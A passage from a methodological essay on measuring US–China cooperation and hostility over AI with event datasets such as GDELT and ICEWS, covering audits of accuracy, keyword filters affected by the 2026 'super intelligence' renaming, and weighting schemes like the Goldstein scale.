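Wang and colleagues also compared the automated datasets with two that relied more on people. One was the Gold Standard Report, which the nonprofit MITRE coded by hand from newswires in Latin America. The other was SPEED, a University of Illinois dataset that combines software with human coders. Across Latin America, the average correlation with the Gold Standard Report was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS, which means each automated series accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the hand-coded one. GDELT and ICEWS correlated with each other at 0.317. SPEED and GDELT recorded a protest on the same day 17.2% of the time, and SPEED and ICEWS did so 10.3% of the time.

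These figures don't show which dataset missed the protests. The datasets also disagree partly because MITRE was looking for local events, while ICEWS was designed to follow strategic interactions, often between states.

In *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2024) tested recall more directly on two crises. They collected 2,020 documents about the Cuban missile crisis and used software to find 51 details that at least five documents mentioned. The same method found 30 details in 971 documents about the Crimea–Donbas crisis of 2014. They then checked by hand which details appeared in each dataset.

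The expert histories used to build ICBe contained 17 of the 51 Cuban details and 23 of the 30 from Crimea–Donbas. The Cuban list included background, such as Cuba's nationalisation of businesses, that a history of the crisis could reasonably omit. ICBe kept nearly all of the Cuban details that its source contained. Its recall was higher than that of every other dataset except ICEWS, but with so few details the team considered the recall rates statistically indistinguishable. Almost every dataset was more likely to include a detail if more documents mentioned it, which is a more useful result for US–China work. Event data should therefore capture summits but could easily miss a minor addition to an export blacklist.

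The precision test is weaker. Douglass and colleagues used a language model to compare the meanings of sentences, and found that coders had given similar labels to similar sentences. This suggests that the coders applied the categories consistently. The test can't detect whether an event's actor and target were swapped, because the team replaced all names with a generic word before running it. It also doesn't measure the share of events that are correct. As further evidence about precision, the team reports that ICEWS recorded 263 detonations of nuclear weapons between 1995 and 2019, many times the number of nuclear tests in those years.

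### From protests to diplomacy

None of these audits covered AI, and most of the evidence concerns protests or violence. There is some reason to expect similar error rates in records of diplomacy. Wang and colleagues also tested the other 19 event categories in GDELT and ICEWS and found similar problems, and Hong's sample was not limited to one type of event.

Missed events should be less common between Washington and Beijing than among protests in Latin America. Wang and colleagues found stronger correlations for countries that the Western press covers often, such as Brazil, and during large surges, such as Venezuela's protests in early 2014. The United States accounts for 26% of GDELT's events and China for 3%, which puts both among the five most covered countries. Software can also identify government ministries more easily than a crowd of protesters, because ministries have fixed names.

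But heavy coverage also produces more duplicates, and reporting on this subject is full of metaphors, like "chip war" and "arms race", that can lead to false records. Coverage is also uneven. Schrodt (2015), in *Event data in forecasting models*, notes that meetings and press conferences get a lot of attention while protracted negotiations get much less. A dataset could therefore record every summit and still miss most of the working-level talks, which matter most to a study of threats and negotiations.

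Two comparisons are more relevant to diplomacy. Schrodt compared ICEWS, which used about 200 sources, with a dataset built only from the BBC's monitoring of foreign broadcasts. The weekly counts in broad categories had correlations of around 0.45 when pairs of actors with many events were given more weight. Hong and colleagues describe a study by Chi Zhipei and a co-author that used GDELT to score US–China relations from 1993 to 2016. The results agreed with Tsinghua University's own scores of China's relations with major powers well enough to show that the approach was feasible. This is encouraging for measuring the relationship as a whole, but an AI series is harder because it covers a few years and uses a small fraction of the records.

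### Which errors cancel out

Defenders of event data reply that random errors matter little in large totals. Schrodt's own reaction to noisy data is to "let the model sort it out", and the arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a month has 70 cooperative and 30 hostile events, a balance of +40, and the software puts each event in the wrong group one time in five. On average it will record 62 cooperative and 38 hostile events, a balance of +24. A month with a true balance of −40 would come out near −24. The errors shrink the balance but, on average, don't change its sign. Chance typically moves the recorded balance about 8 points away from +24, or a third of the balance. With a hundred times as many events, this variation would be only about 3% of the balance.

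If a researcher keeps only the events about AI, a month might have ten left. If seven are cooperative and three are hostile, the same error rate would make the month look balanced or hostile more than a quarter of the time.

The defence also assumes that errors in different records are independent. If 40 outlets reprint a wire story that the software misreads, the dataset gains 40 copies of one mistake. Schrodt showed that extra articles add errors even when journalists write them independently. If the software has a chance p of coding each of n articles about an event correctly, the chance of at least one correct record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected number of wrong records is n(1 − p). When p is 0.8, three articles give a 99% chance of at least one correct record. Going from three articles to a hundred barely improves that chance, but raises the expected number of wrong records from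 0.6 to 20.

The usual remedy is a "one-a-day" filter, which keeps one record of each event type per pair of actors per day. This can greatly increase the proportion of errors. In the example with a hundred articles, the filter reduces the 80 correct records to one. If the 20 wrong ones fall into eight different event types, it keeps eight of them, and precision drops from 80% to 11%. Keeping only one record per pair per day would be no better, because governments often meet and criticise each other on the same day. Schrodt preferred to group the articles by event before coding them.

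Changes in the volume of news don't cancel out either, because they shift every later month's count in the same direction. Ward found that the number of events in ICEWS stayed fairly stable as the number of stories grew, while the number in GDELT rose with the volume of news. Wang and colleagues added that GDELT had expanded its sources without fully disclosing how. If GDELT doubled the number of technology sites it followed between the Geneva talks and the Shenzhen summit, both AI diplomacy and chip controls would appear to grow even if the governments did nothing new.

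Dividing the number of AI events each month by the number of all US–China events corrects for growth in coverage that affects every subject equally, but not for growth in technology news alone. A safer method is to use GDELT's Mentions table, which lists the outlets that reported each event, to keep only the events reported by outlets that GDELT followed throughout the period.

### An audit for a US–China series

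Published error rates go out of date when the software changes, so they can't replace a new audit. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, stated that the coder ACCENT more than doubled the accuracy of the system it replaced in the ICEWS programme. Auditing event records can take considerable work. When Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues tried to list protests in six European countries from GDELT, they needed machine translation, further data collection, trained classifiers and human coding (*Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, 2022). An audit covering only the US and Chinese governments would be much smaller.

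The sample size needed to estimate the proportion of event records that are accurate is n = z²p(1 − p)/d², where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected proportion and d is the margin of error. With a margin of five percentage points and p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample, n is 385, the same minimum that Hong and colleagues used. But if only a tenth of the records are material conflict, a simple random sample of 385 would contain about 38 of them, and the margin of error for that category would be 16 points. That is too imprecise for a category that includes the chip controls.

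It is better to draw five records from each quad class in each month, for a total of 620, or all of a class's records if it has fewer than five that month. The quad classes should follow the researcher's own written rule for export controls.

Two coders then read each article separately and write down whether the event happened, when, who did what to whom, and which quad class it belongs to. They should do this before seeing GDELT's coding, which might influence theirs. If an article is no longer online, they should look for an archived copy. They should also report how many articles they couldn't find, because the missing ones may differ from the rest. A fifth of the protest records that Wang and colleagues started with had no working link.

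A third person settles disagreements, which are likely to be common. ICBe's expert coders agreed on 65% of labels and its student coders on 31%. Agreement was 75–80% on broad questions and 50–60% on the most detailed ones, so it makes sense to judge the quad class before choosing one of CAMEO's 250 codes.

The coders should also report how far their agreement exceeds chance. If each accepts about half of the records, they will agree on about 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

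The table shows invented results for such an audit. For simplicity, it treats every month as having the same number of records.

| Quad class | Share of all records | Sampled | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal cooperation | 60% | 155 | 109 | 70% |
| Material cooperation | 5% | 155 | 62 | 40% |
| Verbal conflict | 25% | 155 | 93 | 60% |
| Material conflict | 10% | 155 | 70 | 45% |

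For material conflict, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/155), or 0.04. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 37% to 53%, so as many as six in ten material conflict records in this series could be wrong.

Overall precision is 64% when each class is weighted by its share of all records. Dividing the 334 correct records by the 620 sampled gives 54%, which is too low because the rare, error-prone classes make up a much larger share of the sample than of the series. The standard error is the square root of the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the four classes, where W is the class's share of all records, p is its precision, and n is the number of records sampled from it. The standard error is 0.025, so the 95% confidence interval is 59% to 69%.

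Precision can also change over time, and this could be mistaken for a change in diplomacy. The 20 records from a single month are too few to detect such a change because the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Combining six months gives 120 records and a margin of about 9 points, which is small enough to detect a large shift.

Duplicates need a separate calculation because a duplicate can describe a real event accurately. For each correct record in the sample, the coders search the full dataset for other records of the same event and count them all, including the sampled one. If there are m records, the sampled record scores 1/m, so a record of a summit with 50 records scores 0.02. The weighted average of these scores estimates the number of distinct events per correct record. An average of 0.4 would mean that 60% of the correct records were repeats.

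To estimate how many events the dataset misses, the researcher needs a list of events from another source. The fifteen rows of the US–China table are a start, but they are too few and too prominent. If GDELT contained 12 of them, recall would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 93% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). A better list would include every relevant export rule and blacklisting from official registers, plus the statements in foreign ministry briefings on randomly chosen days. If GDELT contained 45 of 60 such items, recall would be 75%, with a margin of error of 11 points. The researcher should calculate recall separately for deeds and statements, and for each direction. If GDELT contained most American rules but only half of the Chinese ones, the United States would look more hostile even if the two governments behaved identically.

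## Separating AI from the rest of US–China relations

CAMEO and PLOVER classify events by action, not subject, so a threat over chips and a threat over soybeans can get the same code. Researchers therefore need an issue filter to identify the events about AI. Because AI is a small part of what the two governments discuss, even a filter that looks accurate can return mostly unrelated records. A change of vocabulary can also cause the filter to miss one government's statements, as happened in September 2026.

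### How to add a subject to the records

The most direct method is to follow GDELT's link from each record back to its article and search for mentions of AI. But an article that mentions AI may also report unrelated events. Xinhua's Chinese report on Xi's state visit lists eight points of consensus. One is about AI, and the others include Iran, tariffs, drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. If the software made one record from each point, a filter applied to the whole article would mislabel the other seven as AI events. It is safer to search only the sentence that produced the record and the sentences around it. GDELT's Mentions table gives that sentence's position in the article.

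GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph tags articles by theme. Its tags include the World Bank's list of more than 2,198 topics, according to the GDELT Project's *World Bank Group Topical Taxonomy Now in GKG*. A researcher can search the lookup file described in *New November 2021 GKG 2.0 Themes Lookup* (2021) for tags that might cover AI, then read a sample of articles under each. The date each tag first appeared also matters, because GDELT adds tags over time, including a batch announced in *Over 100 New GKG Themes Added*. A tag that started halfway through the series would look like a sudden surge in AI diplomacy. The tags also describe whole articles, so, as in the panda example, they can't show whether a particular event in an article is about AI.

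Publishers have their own subject tags. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, has had a code for artificial intelligence since August 2020 (*NewsCodes Concept*, 2020). Such tags can stay the same when the vocabulary changes. When Sputnik's Chinese service reported that Washington had renamed AI, it still filed the story under 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). But the hidden descriptions on web pages are less reliable. The page for Trump's executive order on the new name, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has a description about National Adoption Month 2025. Xinhua's report on the September talks has AI in its headline but only "economic and trade issues" in its description.

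Keyword lists take little effort to use, and anyone can see why a text was included, but they miss texts that discuss AI without using the listed words, such as a rule on high-bandwidth memory. A classifier trained on labelled passages can catch more of these. However, one trained on texts from 2024 and 2025 would have had few examples of Washington's new vocabulary and could fail on it without warning.

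The remaining option is to collect a new set of official texts and code each statement with its own subject field. Xinhua's list would become eight rows, only one of which would have AI as its subject. The field should allow several subjects, because Global Times reported that the September AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations. This option takes the most work, but two governments produce a manageable number of readouts, briefings and rules. It is probably the best choice for the main index, with GDELT as a check on events that the official texts leave out.

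### Which subjects count as AI

All these methods need a rule for what counts as AI-related. To show how much the choice matters, the table below counts the fifteen events from the earlier US–China table under different rules.

| Rule | Cooperative | Hostile | Share cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all fifteen events | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| Leave out minerals | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Leave out military AI | 7 | 7 | 50% |
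| Require a recipient from the rival country | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| Leave out chips, minerals and export blacklistings | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Keep only chips and export blacklistings | 2 | 5 | 29% |

With so few events, the percentages are only a demonstration, but the same two and a half years look friendly or hostile depending on which defensible rule is applied.

Including or excluding chips changes the index more than any other choice about scope. Computing power limits what a country can do with AI, and specialists often discuss chips and AI together. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina project, treats export controls, supply chains and AI safety as parts of one agenda. However, an index that included chips would mostly follow American export policy.

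A study of threats has to use chip controls as a proxy for threats against AI projects, so excluding them would leave almost nothing to test. But if chip controls also count towards the hostility of the relationship, the same event would be both cause and effect, and a new chip rule would worsen relations by definition. Researchers can avoid this by labelling chip controls separately and keeping them out of the series that measures the state of the talks.

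The only Chinese action in the table is the ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which came a day after the American chip limits. Including the ban because of that timing would build retaliation into the data, and a later test for retaliation would then find it. A safer rule is to include restrictions on minerals if chipmakers depend on them, regardless of timing.

Rare earths have many uses outside computing, so they should count as AI-related only when the official text connects them to chips or AI. The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that the leaders at the Beijing summit of May 2026 announced no new export controls but that the White House fact sheet raised concerns about rare earths. A filter that counted every mention of rare earths would therefore add an American complaint to the record of the summit that produced the AI dialogue.

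**Model distillation** means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. An American accusation that a Chinese company had distilled an American model would concern both AI and intellectual property. Asia Times (2026) expected frontier AI risks and intellectual property to top the agenda in Washington that September, so such a dispute could easily come up in the same meeting as AI safety. Including distillation would probably make the United States look more hostile, since American companies have more leading closed models to protect. The measure should count complaints that name AI models but not general complaints about patents.

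**AI-enabled hacking** is harder to classify. If hackers use AI to break into a water company, the dispute is about the break-in, and AI is only the tool. Breaking into an AI company to steal or damage a model must count as an AI event, because such attacks include the sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A keyword filter could miss them if the official statement mentioned only "data centres" or "critical infrastructure".

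It also makes sense to include some of the first kind, because a filter should treat friendly and hostile statements on the same matter equally. Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries could together guard against the misuse of AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Most filters would count that as cooperation on AI. If the same filter left out an accusation that one government had misused AI to hack the other, it would record promises but not complaints that they had been broken.

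Including **military AI** adds only the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to the table, but it would be odd to leave out the two governments' most specific agreement on AI. The Shenzhen meeting stays in either way, because Xi also spoke about AI safety in general. An arms sale that included AI-guided drones would not belong in the table, because the dispute would be about the sale rather than the AI.

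Events are hard to filter when the recipient is a company, as with the H20 order to Nvidia. A filter that required a Chinese recipient would drop that order, the later promise of licences, and the blacklisting of Southeast Asian firms. A third-party field like GENOME's would keep all three. Complaints by companies are excluded.

A researcher should write these rules down before seeing any scores, give each subject its own label, and report results under both a narrow and a broad definition of AI. If threats seem to harm talks under only one definition, the finding depends on which definition is used.

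### "SI" and "AI" in September 2026

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that he would officially rename artificial intelligence. The same day, a State Department bureau told its staff to write "super intelligence" in their documents and to use "SI" in remarks, according to *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (Lee, 2026). Xi's state visit ended three days later, and each government published its own account of what the two had agreed.

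The American and Chinese texts describe the same agreement in different terms. The American text is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is Xinhua's list of eight points.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 (China–US artificial intelligence dialogue) |
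| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 (risks and benefits related to artificial intelligence) |
| Channel | "SI incidents" | 人工智能事件 (artificial intelligence incidents) |
| Found by a search for "AI", "artificial intelligence" or 人工智能 | No | Yes |

A filter applied to these passages would find the Chinese half of the agreement but miss the American half, so a directed dataset would show China making a cooperative statement on AI and the United States making none. Applying the filter to the whole fact sheet might happen to catch the American statement, since the White House seems to have mentioned the old term when it announced the new one. The filter would still miss later American texts that used only "SI".

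The two governments also differed over what to call the technology. Berkowitz reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but Xinhua's eight points include no such agreement. In a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "respects the U.S. formulation", and it kept using "artificial intelligence". A coder should record an American claim and a polite Chinese reply, not a joint agreement on the name.

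The missing texts would not all be friendly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence but rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The post is useful evidence of how far Washington wanted the talks to go, but the quoted words do not mention AI.

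News articles are less affected. Berkowitz's report uses both terms, as most journalists did, so a GDELT series would probably still include the summit. The danger is greatest for an index that scores official texts directly, because its American series would record little or nothing in the week that the two governments announced their largest agreement on AI.

### A keyword list with dates

The executive order Trump signed on 29 September told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" everywhere outside statutes and defined it as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A filter can therefore treat the two terms as synonyms. This could change, because the order also gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies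 to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period ended on 28 November, so a researcher should check whether a new definition is narrower.

Agencies adopted the term "super intelligence" at different times. *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Goudsward, 2026) dates the Justice Department's memo to 6 October. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported a wider State Department instruction on 20 October, which exempted legal language and historical records. A keyword list can reflect these dates.

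| From | Texts | Terms to add |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the series | All | "artificial intelligence", "AI", 人工智能 |
| 22 September 2026 | Trump's remarks; State Department texts for international bodies | "super intelligence", "superintelligence", "SI" |
| 25 September 2026 | White House texts on China; Chinese reports about them | The same, plus 超级智能 (super intelligence) |
| 29 September 2026 | The whole executive branch | The same English terms |
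| 6 October 2026 | Justice Department court filings | The same English terms |

The old terms should stay on the list throughout. Giella found in December that the State Department's page for Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, called it an effort on "Super Intelligence" but then used "AI" four times.

Dates matter because the new terms had other meanings before September. "SI" can stand for the International System of Units or *Sports Illustrated*, and a program that ignores capitals and word boundaries will also find it inside "business". The filter should accept "SI" only when it appears as a separate word in capitals and the full phrase appears in the same document.

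"Superintelligence" is harder to handle because its older meaning is also about AI. The word referred to a hypothetical system more capable than any human, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to deter projects to build one. A search for American statements on superintelligence used to find texts about such systems, but since September it has also found texts about the White House's technology competition for children. A researcher studying threats against superintelligence projects has to read each passage and separately label those that use the older meaning.

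### Why an accurate filter can return mostly errors

Even with the right vocabulary, a filter can return mostly irrelevant records when relevant ones are rare. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 US–China records, of which 100 concern AI diplomacy. A filter with 90% recall finds 90 of the 100. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also wrongly accepts 198 of the other 9,900 records. Only 90 of the 288 records it returns concern AI diplomacy, a precision of 31%.

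In general, if π is the share of records that concern AI, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is small, f affects precision far more than r does. In this example, perfect recall would raise precision to only 34%. To reach 80% precision with the same recall, the filter could wrongly accept only about 22 of the 9,900 other records, a false-positive rate of 0.23%.

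The wrong records also pull the index towards the general state of relations. Suppose 60% of the true AI records are cooperative but only 30% of the wrong ones are. The 90 true records would contain 54 cooperative events and the 198 wrong ones about 59, so the filtered series would be 39% cooperative. A reader would think AI diplomacy was going badly when it was going fairly well. If a tariff dispute followed a threat, the dispute could lower the index and make it look as though the threat had damaged the AI talks.

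Precision also changes with the amount of AI news. If 500 of the 10,000 records in a period concerned AI, the same filter would return 450 true and 190 false records, a precision of 70%. The index would measure AI diplomacy fairly well around summits but mostly measure other disputes in quiet periods. Any study of threats must compare these periods, and the comparison would be misleading.

These errors add to mistakes in the event records themselves. In the previous section's hypothetical audit, 64% of records were correct. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 20% of the filtered records would be both about AI and correctly coded.

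### Filtering twice and reading what is left

The usual remedy is to filter in two stages. The first stage is broad so that it misses little, and might accept any article that mentions AI, chips or data centres. The second is stricter and could use a trained classifier or a language model to assess only the passage that produced the event. The stages need different evidence because a second keyword search of the same article would repeat the first one's mistakes. People then read everything that passes both stages.

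The next table continues the illustration. The first stage has 98% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The second keeps 95% of the true records that reach it and 3% of the false ones. The last row assumes that the readers make no mistakes.

| Step | AI records kept | Other records kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single filter | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Broad first stage | 98 | 990 | 9% |
| Strict second stage | 93 | 30 | 76% |
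| Hand review | 93 | 0 | 100% |

The coders have to read only 123 of the 10,000 records, and they end up with more of the AI events than the single filter found. Two coders can do this in a few days. As in the audit, they should not see an event's score while coding it.

Hand review cannot recover events that the filters rejected. Reading a random sample of the rejected records is a weak check for missed events when those events are rare. If the coders read 300 of the 8,912 records rejected at the first stage and found none about AI, the true share could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or about 89 missed events, almost as many as the filters found.

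A better check is to run the filter on AI events the researcher already knows about, such as the export rules and foreign ministry statements collected for the recall test, and see which ones pass. The list should include American texts from before and after 22 September 2026. If the filter finds nine in ten of the earlier texts but only five in ten of the later ones, it is still missing some of the new vocabulary.

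## Turning events into a cooperation and hostility score

After filtering, a researcher has a list of dated AI events, each with a sender, a recipient and a category. To run statistical tests, the researcher must give each event a numerical weight and combine the weights into a weekly score. Most researchers take their weights from the Goldstein scale, which runs from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. The weights are given to decimal places, but there is too little evidence behind them to justify that precision. How a researcher adds them up can also matter more than the weights themselves.

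### Where the weights come from

*A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data* (Goldstein, 1992) assigns weights to the separate events in WEIS to turn them into a continuous series for each pair of countries. The weights are based on the judgements of a small panel of international relations faculty. Goldstein reran several older studies of how great powers respond to each other using the new weights, and the results became slightly more statistically significant. This is modest support for the weights, because wrong weights can also produce significant results.

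GDELT and ICEWS use CAMEO instead of WEIS, so Goldstein's WEIS values have to be converted to CAMEO codes. Schrodt (2007), in *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale*, described making a conversion "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". Schrodt copied Goldstein's values where the two schemes had equivalent codes, filled in the rest, and moved some extreme values to make room for distinctions that WEIS lacked. An earlier project called IDEA had tried a broader survey of experts, but their estimates never converged. Thomas (2015), in *Scaling CAMEO*, later had 158 students rate the categories.

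The table compares some of the original Goldstein weights, listed online in *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*, with those in Schrodt's *CAMEO SCALE* (2007). The categories don't always match exactly.

| Action | Goldstein (WEIS) | Schrodt (CAMEO) |
|---|---|---|
| Military attack | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Threat of force | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Threat of a specific non-military sanction | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Sanction or similar punishment | −5.6 | −8.0 |
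| Criticism | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Neutral statement of policy | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meeting or consultation | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Agreement or stated intention to meet or negotiate | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Lifting of sanctions | +2.9 | +7.0 |
| Substantive or formal agreement | +6.5 | +8.0 |
| Military aid | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The two columns differ most on sanctions, the category closest to chip controls. Goldstein's weights treat threatening a sanction as slightly more hostile than imposing one, while Schrodt's treat imposing one as clearly more hostile. A study of threats could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which set it uses.

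Some of the CAMEO weights produce strange results for AI. A chip rule coded as a sanction gets −8.0, which is more hostile than the −7.0 for a threat to bomb a data centre. Xi's call for more communication on AI risks would get +3.4 as an appeal for cooperation, more than three times the +1.0 for the Geneva talks. Goldstein's panel judged how friendly or hostile an act is, so a researcher interested in costly signals can't use the weights to measure how much an act costs the sender.

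The score also depends on which code an event is given. The remote-access rule gets −4.0 if a coder treats it as an unspecified reduction in relations, −5.0 as an administrative sanction and −8.0 as an economic one. The gap is wider for talks, because "consult" carries +1.0 and "engage in negotiation" +7.0. Many talks now count as visits under GDELT Cloud's narrower definition of negotiation. With Schrodt's weights, each would score +1.9 or +2.8 instead of +7.0, even if the diplomacy itself had not changed.

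Some code numbers changed meaning between versions of CAMEO. In Schrodt's 2007 table, 163 means halting negotiations and 166 means imposing sanctions, but later versions use 163 for sanctions. A script that matched new records to the old table by number would give a chip rule coded as a sanction −6.5 instead of −8.0.

More generally, any fixed weight depends only on the type of action and ignores its context and severity, as *An Ordinal Latent Variable Model of Conflict Intensity* (2022) points out about the Goldstein scale. Adding 140 Chinese companies to a blacklist gets the same weight as adding one. In *Analyzing International Event Data*, Schrodt and Gerner (2000) ask why the same weights should apply to Israel and Lebanon, where military exchanges were common, and to the United States and the Soviet Union, where they almost never happened.

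### How to add up a week

Suppose a week has n events, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and h of the events have negative weights. Researchers usually calculate one or more of these measures:

- The counts by quad class are four separate totals: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict.
- The net sum is S = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.
- The mean is M = S/n.
- The share of hostile events is H = h/n.

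The sum grows with the amount of activity, so a week with ten separate friendly meetings scores higher than a week with one. The mean gives both weeks the same score if the meetings have the same weight. In a week with no events, the sum is zero, just as it is when friendly and hostile events cancel out. The mean is undefined because n, the number of events, is zero. A researcher should leave the mean blank for such a week and publish n beside it.

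Adding weights also implies that enough small events equal one large one. Schrodt and Gerner repeat an old joke about the earlier COPDAB scale, that "3 riots equals a nuclear war". That scale gave inciting a riot a value of 44 and full-scale war 102, so three riots, at 132, outweigh a war. In the CAMEO version of the Goldstein scale, five criticisms at −2.0 each total −10.0, the same score as detonating a nuclear weapon.

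Opposite events can also cancel out in misleading ways. In April 2025, the US government required a licence for the H20 chip, and in July it promised to grant the licences. If a coder records a sanction (−8.0) and then an intention to ease sanctions (+7.0), the episode adds up to −1.0 and almost disappears from the year's total. If the coder records the first step as a reduction in relations (−4.0), the total is +3.0, and the United States looks friendlier than if it had never restricted the chip.

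GDELT Cloud gives no Goldstein score to events in the categories it added to CAMEO, which include technology. Its documentation describes the blank as "not applicable, never neutral". Treating the blanks as zeros would make each of these technology events pull the mean towards zero.

A related mistake is to treat labels as quantities. GDELT numbers its quad classes from 1 (verbal cooperation) to 4 (material conflict), and *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) used these numbers as weights for predicting deaths. Such weights may help a forecasting model, but they don't form a scale of hostility. The average of a friendly statement (1) and a hostile one (3) would be 2, the label for material cooperation.

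### One statement recorded ten times

In an invented week with four cooperative statements at +2 each and one export restriction at −6, the sum is 8 − 6 = +2 and the mean is 2/5 = +0.4. If the dataset records one of the statements ten times because many outlets reported it, there are 14 records, the sum is 26 − 6 = +20, and the mean is 20/14 = +1.43. The share of hostile records drops from 20% to 7%. If the dataset records the restriction ten times instead, the sum is −52 and the mean is −3.71. Duplicates alone can therefore make the same week look much friendlier or much more hostile.

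To see what separate series would fix, suppose that each government made two of the statements, the repeated statement was China's, and the United States imposed the restriction.

| Series | Sum, each event once | Sum, one statement ten times | Mean, each event once | Mean, one statement ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | +2 | +20 | +0.4 | +1.43 |
| Words | +8 | +26 | +2 | +2 |
| Deeds | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
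| US toward China | −2 | −2 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| China toward US | +4 | +22 | +2 | +2 |

Scoring statements and actions separately keeps the restriction visible no matter how often newspapers repeat the statement. Splitting the scores by which country is acting also limits the error to the Chinese series and shows that the American series was negative throughout.

Neither separation removes the duplicates. The means for words and for China stay at +2 only because all the statements in this example have the same weight. If China had made one statement at +2 and another at −2, its mean would be zero, but recording the friendly one ten times would raise it to 18/11, or +1.64. Of the three remedies, only de-duplication can completely restore the original week, and only if the software recognises all ten records as the same statement. A researcher should therefore do all three, then check whether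 the heavily reported weeks still have unusually high or low scores.

The week's sum also depends on the weight given to the restriction. With each event counted once, the sum is +4 if the restriction gets −4, +3 if it gets −5, and zero if it gets −8. A finding that holds for only one of these weights is too fragile to use.

### Whether the exact weights matter

Schrodt and Gerner tested simpler weights on events in the Middle East from 1979 to 1995. They had already divided the period into phases of conflict, and they measured how often a statistical procedure assigned each month to the right phase.

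| Weighting | Months in the right phase |
|---|---|
| Goldstein weights | 85.6% |
| +1 for cooperation, −1 for conflict | 89.7% |
| 1 for every event | 94.4% |
| 1 if a pair of actors had any event that month | 89.2% |
| Goldstein weights with the dates shuffled | 61.0% |

The Goldstein weights did worst of the four real alternatives, though the differences were small. The 61% for shuffled dates is a reason for caution about the other figures, because the procedure had 54 variables to sort months into only seven phases and could do fairly well by chance.

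Schrodt and Gerner also used a search algorithm to look for the best weights. Over 100 runs, it kept finding similar boundaries between phases but with very different weights. On average, the correlation between these weights and Goldstein's was about zero. Because such different weights can produce nearly the same pattern over time, they concluded that finding an ideal set is "probably a hopeless task".

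A simple count of events would not work as a US–China index. In the Middle East of those years, cooperation mostly meant less fighting, so a busy month was usually a bad one. Between Washington and Beijing, a busy month might contain a summit, a round of sanctions or both. Analysts should calculate the index twice, once with Goldstein's weights and once with +1 for cooperative events and −1 for hostile ones. If a result appears only with Goldstein's weights, it depends on the judgement of that small panel and on the values Schrodt assigned in an afternoon.

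### When cooperation and hostility rise together

A single scale from hostile to cooperative assumes that more of one means less of the other. Schrodt and Gerner give the United States and Japan as a counterexample, since they had a great deal of both cooperation and political conflict at the same time. *Scaling CAMEO* tested whether people see hostility and cooperation as ends of one continuum.

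A net score would also hide changes in US–China relations on AI, such as those in November 2026, when chip limits and AI diplomacy both increased.

This could hide effects of threats that a strategist would want to know about. Suppose a typical threat leads to three extra meetings, scored +2 each, and one extra chip restriction, scored −6. The scores sum to zero, so the researcher would report that threats have no effect, even though they led to both meetings and a new restriction.

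The remedy is to keep separate series for cooperation, C, and hostility, K, both as positive numbers. C − K then gives the balance, and C + K gives the amount of activity. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) did this with ICEWS, using monthly counts for each of the four quad classes in each direction, which makes eight series for a pair of countries. *MDAF* (2026), a scheme for coding foreign policy texts, also separates the four classes and adds a fifth for "no policy or statement", so that silence is not mistaken for neutrality.

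Eight series are probably too many for AI alone. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* found material cooperation to be much rarer than other events even across all issues, and the fifteen-row table of US–China events has only one cooperative deed in two and a half years. One event is too few for any statistical method to find a pattern. A workable compromise is to keep weekly series of friendly and hostile words in each direction, and to list the few deeds by date.

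### Letting the data set the scale

A latent-variable model avoids asking experts for weights. It assumes that each pair of countries has a hidden level of hostility, and it estimates that level from the events that tend to happen together. In a simple version, the probability that event type k occurs in month t is

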